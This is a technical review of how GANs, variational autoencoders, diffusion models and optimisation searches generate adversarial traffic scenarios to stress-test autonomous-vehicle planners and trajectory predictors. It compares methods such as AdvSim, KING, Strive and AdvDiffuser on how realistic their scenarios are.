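# Attacking driving planners with generative models: GAN and diffusion methods, and how realistic their scenarios are

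## What is attacked, and the generative models used to attack it

A driving planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that decides where the vehicle goes over the next few seconds. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers have to create them in simulation to test how a planner copes, often by steering the simulated cars near the planner's vehicle until it crashes. Many researchers now do this steering with generative models, which are neural networks that learn from examples and produce new samples resembling them. They hope that the traffic that causes the crash will still look realistic. Anyone relying on such a test needs to know whether it does, and whether it looks more realistic than traffic produced by a plain search.

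In a simple case, the ego vehicle, meaning the simulated vehicle that the planner drives, is travelling at 15 metres per second when a car doing 10 pulls across from the next lane, leaving a gap of 10 metres. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a common measure of urgency called the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Here it is two seconds. A planner that reacts at once can match the car's speed before the gap closes by braking at a little over 1.25 metres per second squared. But if the planner had forecast that the car would stay in its lane, and needs 1.8 seconds to revise the forecast, only one metre of gap remains when it starts to brake. Avoiding contact then takes 12.5 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so the ego vehicle hits the car and the tester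 has found a flaw worth fixing.

### Where the attack enters

Most descriptions split an autonomous driving system into stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses those forecasts to pick a path for the ego vehicle, and control converts the path into steering and acceleration. Papers differ on where prediction belongs. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts it inside planning, while *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) puts it inside perception. End-to-end systems have no separate stages and turn sensor data directly into driving commands.

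*AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a diffusion-based attack, counts prediction, planning and control together as "the planner". This makes sense for this kind of test, because a crash alone is not enough to tell which of the three went wrong. In the cut-in case the forecast was wrong, but a perfect forecast followed by braking too gently would have led to the same crash.

In a scenario attack, the tester changes what the other cars do without altering the sensors or the code, then gives the planner the cars' positions and watches how it responds. Ding and colleagues point out that a test of motion planning can therefore work with trajectories, which have far fewer dimensions than images or laser scans. This reduces the computation the attack needs, but a planner that passes may still fail on the road because its cameras failed to detect a car.

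### The attack as an objective

Ding and colleagues define a driving scenario by three ingredients: the static surroundings (road shape, signs), the starting conditions of everything that moves, and the behaviour that follows. The attacks of interest here mostly keep the first two and alter the third. The clearest statement of what they look for comes from Xu, Petiushko and colleagues (2025), in *DiffScene*, another diffusion-based method:

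$$\arg\max_{\tau_{sv}} \; R_{adv}(\tau_{sv}, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\tau_{sv}) < c$$

Here $\tau_{sv}$ stands for the trajectories of the adversarial vehicles, the simulated road users whose motion the attacker chooses, and $f$ for the driving software under test. $R_{adv}$ measures how much danger those trajectories create for the ego vehicle, for instance by how often it collides. $C$ measures how unnatural the trajectories are, and $c$ is the most unnaturalness the tester will tolerate.

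Xie and colleagues write the task more loosely. A planner normally minimises a cost that covers safety and comfort, and their attacker picks the surrounding trajectories that maximise it. No limit on unnaturalness appears in their formula, because the traffic model from which they draw the trajectories has to supply the realism. (They also use the letter $C$ for the planner's cost, the opposite of its role in DiffScene, which is a trap for anyone reading the two papers side by side.)

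In a third version, from the survey by Ding and colleagues, the goal is to find the parameters of a scenario distribution whose average risk is as high as possible. An optimisation-based attack searches anew in each scene for the single most harmful trajectory, whereas a generative attack samples from a trained model and can therefore produce many different failures in the same scene. Ding and colleagues want a test to include as many distinct dangerous scenarios as possible.

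Without the limit, the attacker could maximise risk by making the adversarial vehicle swerve into the ego vehicle's door at full speed. Good and bad planners would both fail that test, so the result couldn't be used to rank them or to find faults a developer could fix. Removing the risk term instead would leave the attacker with ordinary traffic, where Ding and colleagues describe safety-critical situations as extremely rare.

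A natural scenario can still leave the ego vehicle almost no way to avoid a collision. For example, another car might change lanes smoothly but leave a gap of one metre instead of ten, as careless drivers do. A tester may therefore also want the scenario to be solvable, meaning that some feasible action by the ego vehicle would have avoided the collision. The objective above does not include this requirement. Xie and colleagues also think it is unclear how much highly improbable hazards help to make vehicles safer, and suggest that estimating how likely a simulated scenario is in real traffic might be more useful.

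In practice, the budget $c$ is also softer than its formal definition suggests, because Xu and colleagues combine danger and naturalness in one weighted sum. The only naturalness term in their experiments penalises the adversarial vehicle for departing from a typical driving speed, so a bizarre path driven at a normal speed is not penalised. The method relies on the trained diffusion model to keep the path sensible.

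### Three attacks that are easy to confuse

Papers with nearly interchangeable titles attack quite different things.

Zhang and colleagues attack the prediction stage. They imagine an attacker who drives a real car near the victim along a slightly altered path. The predictor takes the past few seconds of this altered motion as its input. By default, the car stays within one metre of its normal path, in lanes about 3.7 metres wide, and keeps its speed and acceleration within the range found in the data. In their main example, the car drives straight on, but the predictor forecasts a lane change and the victim brakes unnecessarily, which could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. Across ten combinations of predictor and dataset, the attack raised prediction error by around 150 per cent, and 62.2 per cent of the attacks shifted the forecast by more than half a lane width. Cao, Xiao and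 colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, illustrate a worse outcome, in which the planner acts on the false forecast and crashes.

Adv-GAN is one of these prediction attacks, though it is often grouped with other kinds of attack. In *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Fan, Wang and Li (2024) train a generative model to produce misleading paths, then adjust the paths with a model of vehicle motion so that a car could drive them. They report a large deviation in the forecast, which may or may not lead to a crash, so their results can't be compared directly with a collision rate.

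Scenario attacks such as DiffScene and AdvDiffuser change the future motion of the other vehicles. The planner may forecast that motion correctly and still fail because it brakes too late or leaves itself no room to maneuver. The attack succeeds if the ego vehicle collides or, in some versions, if it drives uncomfortably or cannot finish its route.

In other work, the generative model is the target of the attack. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks four planners that use generative techniques to choose the ego vehicle's path. Each planner takes camera images, scores a fixed set of candidate trajectories (up to 16,384) with a learned network, and returns the one with the highest score. The gap between the best score and the next is often small. The attack changes each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8/255 of its range, which can switch the choice from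 a safe candidate to an unsafe one without any change in how other cars move. Collision rates under attack reached between 25.8 and 50.7 per cent, depending on the planner.

The categories of attack overlap somewhat. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the layer they target, with doctored sensor input under perception and corrupted trajectories under planning. But the attack in *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, 2025) manipulates sensor input to mislead a trajectory predictor, by placing objects near the adversarial vehicle to shift the lidar readings.

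A literature search will also return papers with the same or similar names that have nothing to do with traffic. An AdvGAN from 2018 and another AdvDiffuser from 2023 both alter pictures to fool image classifiers.

### Generative adversarial networks

An attacker needs a traffic prior to keep an attack natural. This is a model trained on recorded driving that generates plausible motion or scores how plausible a given motion is. Three families of generative model dominate, and each gives the attacker a different way to control the motion.

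Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other, an arrangement now known as a GAN. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and outputs a sample, which for present purposes is a trajectory. The discriminator $D$ takes a trajectory and outputs the probability that it came from the data and not from the generator. They liken the pair to counterfeiters and police. The training problem is

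$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first average, over recorded trajectories, is largest when $D$ outputs values close to 1, and the second, over generated trajectories, is largest when it outputs values close to 0. Training alternates between updating $D$ to increase the sum and updating $G$ to decrease it by making generated trajectories harder to distinguish from recorded ones. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, the generated trajectories would follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the discriminator would output one half for everything because it could not tell them apart. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their proofs do not cover networks of limited size, so how close a real GAN gets to this is an empirical question.

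GANs appeal to attackers because they are fast. Once trained, the generator produces a trajectory in a single pass, without a search in each new scene. The attacker can also add a term to the generator's loss that rewards harm to the target. The discriminator then pushes the output towards recorded driving, while the added term pushes it towards harming the target.

A GAN's generator can collapse, turning many different random inputs into the same output, and a tester would then get the same cut-in over and over. A GAN also gives no explicit probability for what it produces, so a tester can't use it to calculate how likely a particular trajectory is in real traffic. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that training a GAN means finding the equilibrium of a game, which is harder than minimising a single loss.

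The word "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" refers only to the contest between the two networks. A GAN trained on traffic has no tendency to cause crashes unless someone adds something that steers it toward them. The original GAN paper distinguished GANs from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a trained network. Adv-GAN combines the two ideas.

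### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, also use a pair of networks, but these two cooperate. An encoder takes a trajectory $x$ and returns a range of suitable latent codes, a latent code $z$ being a short vector that summarises the trajectory. A decoder turns a code back into a trajectory. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \; - \; KL\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

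where $q$ is the encoder, $p(x|z)$ the decoder, and $p(z)$ a fixed reference distribution, normally a standard bell curve in every dimension. The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the original trajectory. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges the encoder for codes that stray from the bell curve. Without that charge the encoder could scatter its codes anywhere, and the space between them might decode to nonsense. With it, a random draw from the bell curve should decode to something like real driving.

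The attacker searches by adjusting the latent code, which the decoder turns into a whole path. Moving each point of a trajectory separately can easily produce a car that jerks sideways. Every step of the decoder is differentiable, so the attacker can compute which small change to the code brings the adversarial vehicle closer to the ego vehicle, make that change, and repeat. Strive, a 2022 method that later papers use as a baseline, works this way.

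So Strive contains a generative model but runs a new search in every scene. Anyone claiming that generative attacks are more realistic than optimised ones has to specify which group Strive belongs to. AdvDiffuser and DiffScene both treat it as a search-based competitor, but its realism comes from a learned model, as theirs does. The search also has a weakness, because the decoder learned from codes near the centre of the bell curve, and an attacker who pushes the code far outside that region has no assurance about what the decoder will produce.

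### Diffusion models

The last family builds a sample gradually. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such models could produce high-quality images. The method starts by destroying data in small steps:

$$x_k = \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\; x_{k-1} + \sqrt{\beta_k}\; \epsilon$$

Each step shrinks the sample slightly and adds fresh random noise $\epsilon$, and the small number $\beta_k$ sets how much. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_k$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. At the end about 0.6 per cent of the original signal's amplitude survives, and the sample is noise for all practical purposes. Nothing in this direction needs learning. The learned part runs backwards:

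$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_k}}\left(x_k - \frac{\beta_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\; \epsilon_\theta(x_k, k)\right) + \sigma_k z$$

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in $x_k$, and the formula removes a fraction of it. $\bar\alpha_k$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta$ up to step $k$, and $\sigma_k z$ adds a little new noise so that repeated runs give different results. Training adds a known amount of noise to a clean sample and penalises the squared error in the network's estimate of that noise. This is ordinary regression, so it does not require balancing two networks against each other as a GAN does.

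To apply this to driving, Xu and colleagues write a trajectory as a table in which each column gives the vehicle's state and action at one moment, and they denoise all the columns together. The index $k$ marks the denoising step, not the time in the drive, so halfway through denoising the table already covers the whole trajectory but is still noisy.

A diffusion model generates a sample over many denoising steps, and the attacker can intervene in each one. The usual technique, guidance, shifts every step along the gradient of a chosen objective, such as closeness to the ego vehicle, without changing the traffic model. AdvDiffuser uses a small, separate reward model for the adversarial objective, and Xie and colleagues adjust only that model to attack a new planner. A GAN with harm built into its loss has no separate adversarial model, so its generator would need retraining.

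Diffusion requires more computation because each denoising step needs another pass through the network. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) also warns that diffusion scenarios can look plausible but be dynamically inconsistent without added physical constraints or output filtering. The denoising formula does not include limits such as a vehicle's turning circle or maximum braking force. AdvDiffuser addresses this by running the diffusion on latent codes and passing the result through a decoder that includes a simple bicycle model of vehicle motion. This makes it partly a variational autoencoder, and such hybrids are one reason to check how a method works before relying on its label.

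### Datasets, simulators and loops

A traffic prior can only be as natural as the driving it learned from. Xie and colleagues use nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and sampled twice a second. They split the scenes into eight-second pieces and have the model generate the last six seconds from the first two. This gives only twelve points per vehicle, which can miss the details of hard braking or a quick steering movement. nuPlan, a larger dataset from the same company, has more than a thousand hours of driving and includes a simulator for scoring planners.

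CARLA is an open-source simulator with three-dimensional streets and vehicle physics. A researcher can run a full driving system in it but has to decide how the other cars behave. For DiffScene, Xu and colleagues trained several driving programs in CARLA by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), collected 6,995 of their trajectories, and trained the diffusion model on those. Their reference for normal driving in the evaluation also comes from such a program. When DiffScene's scenarios score as natural, it means they resemble the driving of programs trained in simulation, which is weak evidence that they resemble human driving.

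In log replay, the simplest way to turn a recording into a test, the planner drives the ego vehicle while every other car repeats its recorded path, whatever the ego vehicle does. If the planner brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind keeps to its recorded speed and can hit the ego vehicle, which counts as a collision even though a real driver would have prevented it. In the AdvDiffuser experiments, a simple rule-based planner collided in 8.45 per cent of replayed scenes without any attack. Xie and colleagues use that figure as the baseline for judging an attack, and a collision rate reported without such a baseline is hard to interpret.

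Log replay is a form of open-loop testing, in which at least one side follows a fixed path. When the ego vehicle is the fixed side, the tester compares the planner's proposed path with the recorded one but never executes it, so small errors cannot grow into large ones. In closed-loop testing, the planner and the other vehicles react to each other until the scenario ends.

Attacks, like planners, differ in whether they replan as the scene unfolds. DiffScene generates the adversarial vehicle's entire trajectory in one denoising run. This saves time, but if the ego vehicle slows down early, the adversarial vehicle may cut into empty road. AdvDiffuser plans the surrounding vehicles' motion as the scene unfolds, so it can try again. A collision rate measured with a fixed adversarial path may therefore understate how often an attack that replans could cause a collision. It may also overstate it,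 because a vehicle on a fixed path can't brake or swerve to avoid the ego vehicle.

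## The comparison standard: attacks that optimise a trajectory

Papers that propose a generative attack usually compare it with older trial-and-error methods, most often AdvSim, KING and Strive, which all appeared in 2021 or 2022. The tester takes an ordinary scene, changes how one car drives, runs the planner, measures how close the planner came to crashing and uses the result to choose the next change. All three methods use the same simple model of how a car moves, and much of the argument about their realism concerns what that model leaves out.

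### The bicycle model

A search that could place the adversarial vehicle anywhere at any moment would be free to slide it sideways into the ego vehicle. To rule this out, the attacker searches over steering and acceleration, and a model of vehicle motion works out the path. The standard choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture Using a Kinematic Bicycle Model*, write it as

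$$\dot X = V\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot Y = V\sin(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{V}{l_r}\sin\beta$$

$$\dot V = u_1, \qquad \dot\delta = u_2, \qquad \beta = \arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right)$$

A dot means a rate of change. $X$ and $Y$ give the position of the car's centre of gravity, $\psi$ its heading, $V$ its speed and $\delta$ the angle of the front wheel. The distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$. The angle $\beta$ is the difference between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of gravity travels. The only control inputs are the acceleration $u_1$ and the rate $u_2$ at which $\delta$ changes.

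At low speed, these equations guarantee a path that a car could drive. The car can't jump sideways or turn on the spot, and its turning circle has a radius of $l_r/\sin\beta$. The radius is 4.9 metres for a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, its centre of gravity midway between them and its front wheel turned 30 degrees.

That radius doesn't depend on speed. On the same circle at 15 metres per second, the car would need a sideways acceleration of 46 metres per second squared, nearly five times gravity, which ordinary tyres can't supply. *The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) lists wheel slip, pitch and roll among the things the bicycle model neglects. Polack and colleagues compared the bicycle model with a more detailed vehicle model and found that the bicycle model holds only while sideways acceleration stays below half the friction coefficient times gravity. On a dry road, where the coefficient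 is near 1, their formula allows this car a wheel angle of about 29 degrees at 5 metres per second but only 3.4 degrees at 15. An attack without such a limit can still produce physically impossible swerves.

The equations also don't describe how drivers behave. A car that crosses into the oncoming lane of an empty road and heads straight for the ego vehicle satisfies all of them. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, the paper that introduced Strive. They built a plain attack that optimises one car's acceleration and turning through the bicycle model, with penalties for harsh acceleration and for leaving the road. In 139 scenes where both this attack and Strive caused a crash, the plain attack's car accelerated about twice as hard on average as Strive's. Strive's paths also pass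 through a bicycle model, so its gentler acceleration most likely came from what it had learned from recorded traffic.

### Searching with and without gradients

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, treat the whole driving system, from lidar readings to planned path, as a black box that they can run but can't look inside. They pick the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle in a six-second recording and sample 200,000 trajectories for it from the bicycle model, capping forward acceleration at 2 metres per second squared and sideways acceleration at 3. They discard every trajectory that leaves the road, hits another vehicle or hits the recording car on the path its human driver took. Then the search begins:

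1. A search algorithm proposes changes to the vehicle's acceleration and to the curvature of its path at each moment, and sometimes to its starting position, heading and speed.
2. The bicycle model turns the proposal into a path, and AdvSim replaces that path with the nearest one that survived the earlier filtering.
3. A lidar simulator erases the vehicle from the recorded laser scans and inserts it at its new positions, hiding whatever would now be behind it.
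4. The driving system plans the next five seconds. A score rates the plan for collisions and for departures from the human driver's path, and the search algorithm uses that score to make its next proposal.

Wang and colleagues tried several search algorithms, and Bayesian optimisation worked best. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries changes that look promising or whose scores are still uncertain. With 75 runs per scene, it produced collisions in 28.5 per cent of scenes for a planner called P3, compared with 23.3 per cent for a genetic algorithm with 1,600 runs. As a side effect, the filtering keeps the path that the human drove clear, so the scenario is solvable. But the evaluation is open loop, because the driving system commits to a single five-second plan.

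Black-box search gets harder as the attacker controls more vehicles. AdvSim's collision rate for P3 fell from 33.5 per cent with two adversarial vehicles to 26.9 per cent with five, perhaps because the sampled trajectories included too few workable combinations. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) has an even larger search space. Its scenes last 20 seconds, with four steps per second and two controls per step, so an attack with four vehicles requires choosing 640 numbers.

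KING gets around this with gradients. Every step of the bicycle model is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in steering at second three would alter the distance between two cars at second eight, and can do this for all 640 numbers at once. Each iteration runs the scene with the planner reacting, moves every vehicle with the bicycle model as a stand-in for the CARLA simulator's own physics, and then computes a cost:

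$$\mathcal{C} = \phi_{ego} + \lambda\,\phi_{adv} + \gamma\,\phi_{road}$$

The first term is the average distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversarial vehicle, so lowering the cost brings the two closer. The second term rises when adversarial vehicles come too close to one another, and the third rises when they approach the edge of the road. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much these penalties count. KING repeatedly adjusts the controls in the direction that lowers the cost and reruns the scene until the ego vehicle collides or the time budget runs out.

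When an adversarial vehicle brakes, its gap to the ego vehicle changes both because it slows down and because the planner responds. KING's gradient includes only the first effect. Including the second would require gradients through the planner and through the software that renders its input, which many systems don't provide. Where Hanselmann and colleagues could compute the full gradient, each iteration took 3.27 seconds instead of 1.90, and the attack found collisions in fewer scenes within the same time (75.8 per cent against 82.5). They suspect that the planner's response will matter more once planners become harder to attack.

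KING's objective has no term for how people drive. An adversarial vehicle is not penalised for driving towards oncoming traffic as long as it stays on the road and away from the other adversarial vehicles, and head-on collisions were among the most frequent results. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that realism depends on which penalties the tester includes. They consider the ones they chose sufficient to find meaningful scenarios, and say they are looking for rare situations rather than everyday ones.

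### Searching inside a traffic model

Strive searches over latent codes instead of steering commands. Its traffic model is a variational autoencoder that takes two seconds of recorded motion and a map, gives each vehicle a code of 32 numbers, and decodes the codes into the next six seconds of motion. The decoder moves all the vehicles forward one step at a time so each can respond to the others. It passes every predicted acceleration through the bicycle model. Rempe and colleagues trained the traffic model on cars and trucks from nuScenes.

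The search starts from codes that reproduce a recorded scene and runs for 200 iterations. Each iteration decodes the codes, gives the resulting traffic to the planner and records how the planner drives. Since the planner may be a closed program without gradients, Strive also assigns the ego vehicle a code, and keeps adjusting it so that the decoded path matches what the planner really did. This copy is differentiable. The attack can then adjust the other vehicles' codes to reduce

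$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \delta_t^i \,\big\|y_t^i - \hat y_t^{\,plan}\big\|^2$$

where $y_t^i$ is the position of vehicle $i$ at time $t$ and $\hat y_t^{\,plan}$ is the position of the planner's copy. The weights $\delta_t^i$ add up to one and are largest for the vehicle and moment closest to a collision. The tester therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which car will cause the crash, although Strive excludes cars behind the ego vehicle to avoid malicious rear-end collisions.

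To keep the traffic plausible, another term penalises codes that the traffic model considers unlikely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{prior} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma^i \log p(z^i \mid X, \mathcal{M}), \qquad \gamma^i = 1 - \sum_t \delta_t^i$$

Here $z^i$ is a vehicle's code, $X$ the recorded past, $\mathcal{M}$ the map and $N$ the number of vehicles other than the ego vehicle. The weight $\gamma^i$ is close to 1 for a bystander, so the penalty applies almost in full, and close to 0 for the car about to cause the crash. Rempe and colleagues loosened the penalty because their training data contains no collisions, and with a large penalty they had difficulty making any car hit the planner. In their code the weight falls from 1 to 0.005 for the most likely attacker. The car whose realism is most in doubt therefore faces a two-hundredth of the normal penalty, although the bicycle model still keeps its path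 drivable.

A crash found this way may have been unavoidable, for instance because several cars boxed in the ego vehicle. Strive therefore runs another optimisation, starting from the crash, that holds the other vehicles close to their adversarial paths and adjusts the ego vehicle's code to find an escape. The new path must avoid the other vehicles and the road edge and still be likely under the traffic model. Strive follows the ego vehicle for eight seconds instead of six, so that an escape can't end with the car about to hit something else. If the search fails, Rempe and colleagues discard the scenario. They found a way out of 86.8 per cent of the crashes involving their rule-based planner.

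That figure probably overstates how many of the crashes a good planner would have avoided. The solution search uses the adversarial vehicle's exact future motion, which a planner on the road wouldn't have. The other vehicles can also shift slightly during the search, because the decoder adjusts their motion in response to the ego vehicle's. Hanselmann and colleagues instead tested KING's scenarios with a rule-based driver that had full access to the simulation, and it couldn't avoid a crash in about a fifth of them.

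### What the search costs

Every new scene needs a new search, and every search runs the planner many times. AdvSim's 75 runs take about three and a half minutes on one graphics processor. Hanselmann and colleagues allow KING three minutes per route, enough for about 95 iterations, and Strive needs six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles. Without its differentiable copy of the planner, Strive would have to estimate gradients by changing each number slightly in turn and rerunning the planner. Strive tested this method with its plain bicycle attack, and it was about 40 times slower, taking several hours per scenario. Current hardware would shorten these times but wouldn't reduce the number of planner runs. A trained generator does most of this work once, during training.

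The crashes also depend heavily on the planner used in the search. Wang and colleagues tested P3, a stronger planner, on scenarios that AdvSim had found for a simple imitation-learning system. P3 collided in 6.8 per cent of them, compared with 8.5 per cent of the unmodified recordings.

Even a small update to the same planner can make old scenarios less effective. Hanselmann and colleagues set aside some KING scenarios in which their planner always crashed, then trained the planner further on ordinary traffic alone. Its collision rate on those scenarios fell from 100 to 57 per cent. KING's adversarial vehicles follow fixed paths once the search is over, so a planner that arrives at the junction a little earlier may miss them. A developer who tests an update on old scenarios can easily mistake this for progress, and would need to run the search again to check whether the planner had improved.

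The adversarial behaviour can also drift away from normal driving as the search continues, because each iteration pushes the cars closer together and only the penalties counteract this. If no ordinary manoeuvre leads to a crash, the search either fails or produces a stranger one. *ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) identifies diverging, unrealistic trajectories and collisions that no planner could avoid as problems when optimising recorded scenes, and adds rules to suppress both. KING limits the drift somewhat by stopping at the first collision. AdvSim can't drift beyond its filtered set of trajectories, but some of them may be odd from the start because they come from the bicycle model.

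### Where optimisation ends and generation begins

Strive is not the only search-based attack that relies on a trained model. IntSim does too, but it divides the work differently. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions*, use optimisation to decide where the adversarial vehicle should end up, and a learned model to decide how it gets there. The optimisation solves

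$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_a(a_t) + \lambda \log p_j(j_t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{ego}_t - x^{adv}_t\| \le d \;\text{ for some } t$$

with further limits on speed, acceleration, turning and leaving the road. The functions $p_a$ and $p_j$ describe how often human drivers produce a given acceleration $a_t$ or jerk $j_t$ (the rate at which acceleration changes), and $d$ is the distance between the two positions $x$ that counts as a collision. KING looks for a crash and penalises some kinds of odd behaviour, whereas IntSim insists on a crash with the ego vehicle's expected path and looks for the most ordinary way to cause it. IntSim then keeps only the final position. A prediction model trained on recorded driving fills in a path to that position, and this model doesn't have to produce a crash.

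Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. When they used the optimised path directly, its accelerations matched human driving even more closely than those of the complete method. But when they followed each path past the crash, 16.0 per cent of the cars left the road, compared with 10.4 per cent for the complete method. Normal acceleration figures are therefore weak evidence that a car is being driven sensibly.

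They then kept the prediction model but chose its goal by a cruder rule, placing it somewhere between the adversarial vehicle and a point on the ego vehicle's expected path. Collisions nearly doubled, but 20.3 per cent of the adversarial vehicles left the road before the collision, up from 9.9 per cent, and their accelerations were very unlike those of human drivers. Training on real traffic doesn't help much if the attacker sets a goal where no driver would go. The same problem applies to generative attacks, which also have to push a trained model towards a crash.

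SAGA's description, by contrast, makes it sound more generative than it is. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present it in *SAGA* as a network inspired by GANs, with a generator and a "victim model", which is the planner under test. It has no discriminator, so no part of it learns to tell recorded driving from generated driving, and they say that it replaces adversarial training with direct gradient optimisation. In each scene, SAGA adjusts steering and acceleration through the bicycle model until the planner crashes. Its cost function is close to KING's with an added term for speed, and the optimisation takes about 350 iterations to converge. As evidence of realism, the paper reports that 94.2 per cent of scenarios respect physical limits such as a maximum acceleration of 8 metres per second squared. That limit is close to an emergency stop, so the check shows that a car could drive the path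 but gives little evidence of whether anyone would.

Other recent methods rely more equally on search and sampling. *RiskStage* (2026) uses a diffusion model to propose 256 paths for the adversarial vehicle, scores and refines them, and follows the best one until it replans. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) adds optimisation to the diffusion process and can tailor its scenarios to a particular planner.

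A practical way to sort these methods is by whether the attack searches for the adversarial motion anew in each scene or samples it from a trained model. It helps to record separately what keeps the motion normal, because either kind of attack can use a learned traffic prior.

| Method | How it finds the motion in a new scene | What keeps the motion normal | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | Black-box search over acceleration and curvature | Physical limits and filtered paths | Optimisation-based |
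| KING, SAGA | Gradient search over steering and acceleration | Bicycle model and hand-written penalties | Optimisation-based |
| Strive | Gradient search over latent codes | Learned traffic model, with a looser penalty for the attacker | Optimisation-based, learned prior |
| IntSim | Search for a goal, then a predicted path | Human acceleration statistics and a learned prediction model | Optimisation-based, learned prior |
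| RiskStage | 256 sampled paths, then scoring and refinement | Diffusion model | Mixed |

Guided diffusion is a borderline case under this test. It follows a gradient at every denoising step, much as KING does at every iteration, but it counts as generative because a single denoising run produces the finished trajectory.

If a diffusion attack's scenarios look more natural than KING's, the reason could be the sampling or the learned traffic model, because KING has neither. If they look more natural than Strive's, that is better evidence for the sampling, because Strive also learned from recorded traffic. This holds only if both attacks learned from the same data and caused crashes about equally often.

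## Training a GAN to produce adversarial driving

A GAN that produces adversarial driving doesn't need a new search in every scene, but it has to learn dangerous driving from recorded traffic that contains almost none. Adv-GAN avoids this problem by attacking the trajectory predictor, which a small change to an ordinary path can mislead. RouteGAN learns partly from artificial near-collisions. Some imitation-learning methods first train a humanlike driver, then reward it for crashing into the ego vehicle.

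### Adv-GAN and the optimised attacks on predictors

Fan and colleagues built Adv-GAN around an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. The discriminator compares the generated paths with recorded driving, and a separate step then adjusts the generated paths with a kinematics model. On three public datasets, Adv-GAN attacked predictors more effectively than an existing method did.

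In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues identify the datasets as ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes. They class the attack as white-box, meaning it needs access to the predictor's internals. They also describe the adjustment step differently, as model predictive control under realism and safety constraints. Model predictive control tries out control inputs on a model of the vehicle and keeps the best sequence, so it could well use the kinematics model that Fan and colleagues mention. The safety constraints are harder to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' account, which mentions only drivability as the purpose of the step.

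The survey lists Adv-GAN among attacks on trajectory planners, but readers have to infer any harm to the planner from the wrong forecast. Li and colleagues list two optimisation-based attacks on predictors under the same heading, and these give a better idea of how reliable that inference is.

Zhang and colleagues start with a random disturbance to a car's path and improve it over up to 100 gradient steps. Whenever the path breaks a limit, they shrink the whole disturbance until speed, acceleration and jerk are back within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. They count a path as natural if it stays within these limits, but such a path can still look odd. The adversarial cars kept changing their acceleration, and a simple threshold on how much it varied caught 88 per cent of them, although it also flagged 27 per cent of ordinary trajectories. A discriminator could learn to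 detect this pattern and train the generator to avoid it, which is probably the best argument for Adv-GAN's design. But Fan and colleagues claim an advantage over the existing method in attack performance, which doesn't show whether their paths are harder to tell from real ones.

The limits were also too loose. Cao and colleagues point out that accelerations estimated from positions as sparse as those in nuScenes can exceed 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. Their attack, AdvDO, reconstructs a denser path with the bicycle model and then optimises the path's acceleration and curvature. In their main comparison, 9 to 14 per cent of the earlier attack's paths broke the curvature limit, depending on the predictor, and none of AdvDO's did.

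The earlier attack almost stopped working under realistic limits. For a predictor called AgentFormer with access to a map, the average forecast error was 1.83 metres without an attack, 2.34 under the original attack, 1.88 under the constrained version and 3.39 under AdvDO. Much of the original attack's success seems to have depended on motion that no car could produce, so a claim to beat an existing attack means little unless both obey the same limits.

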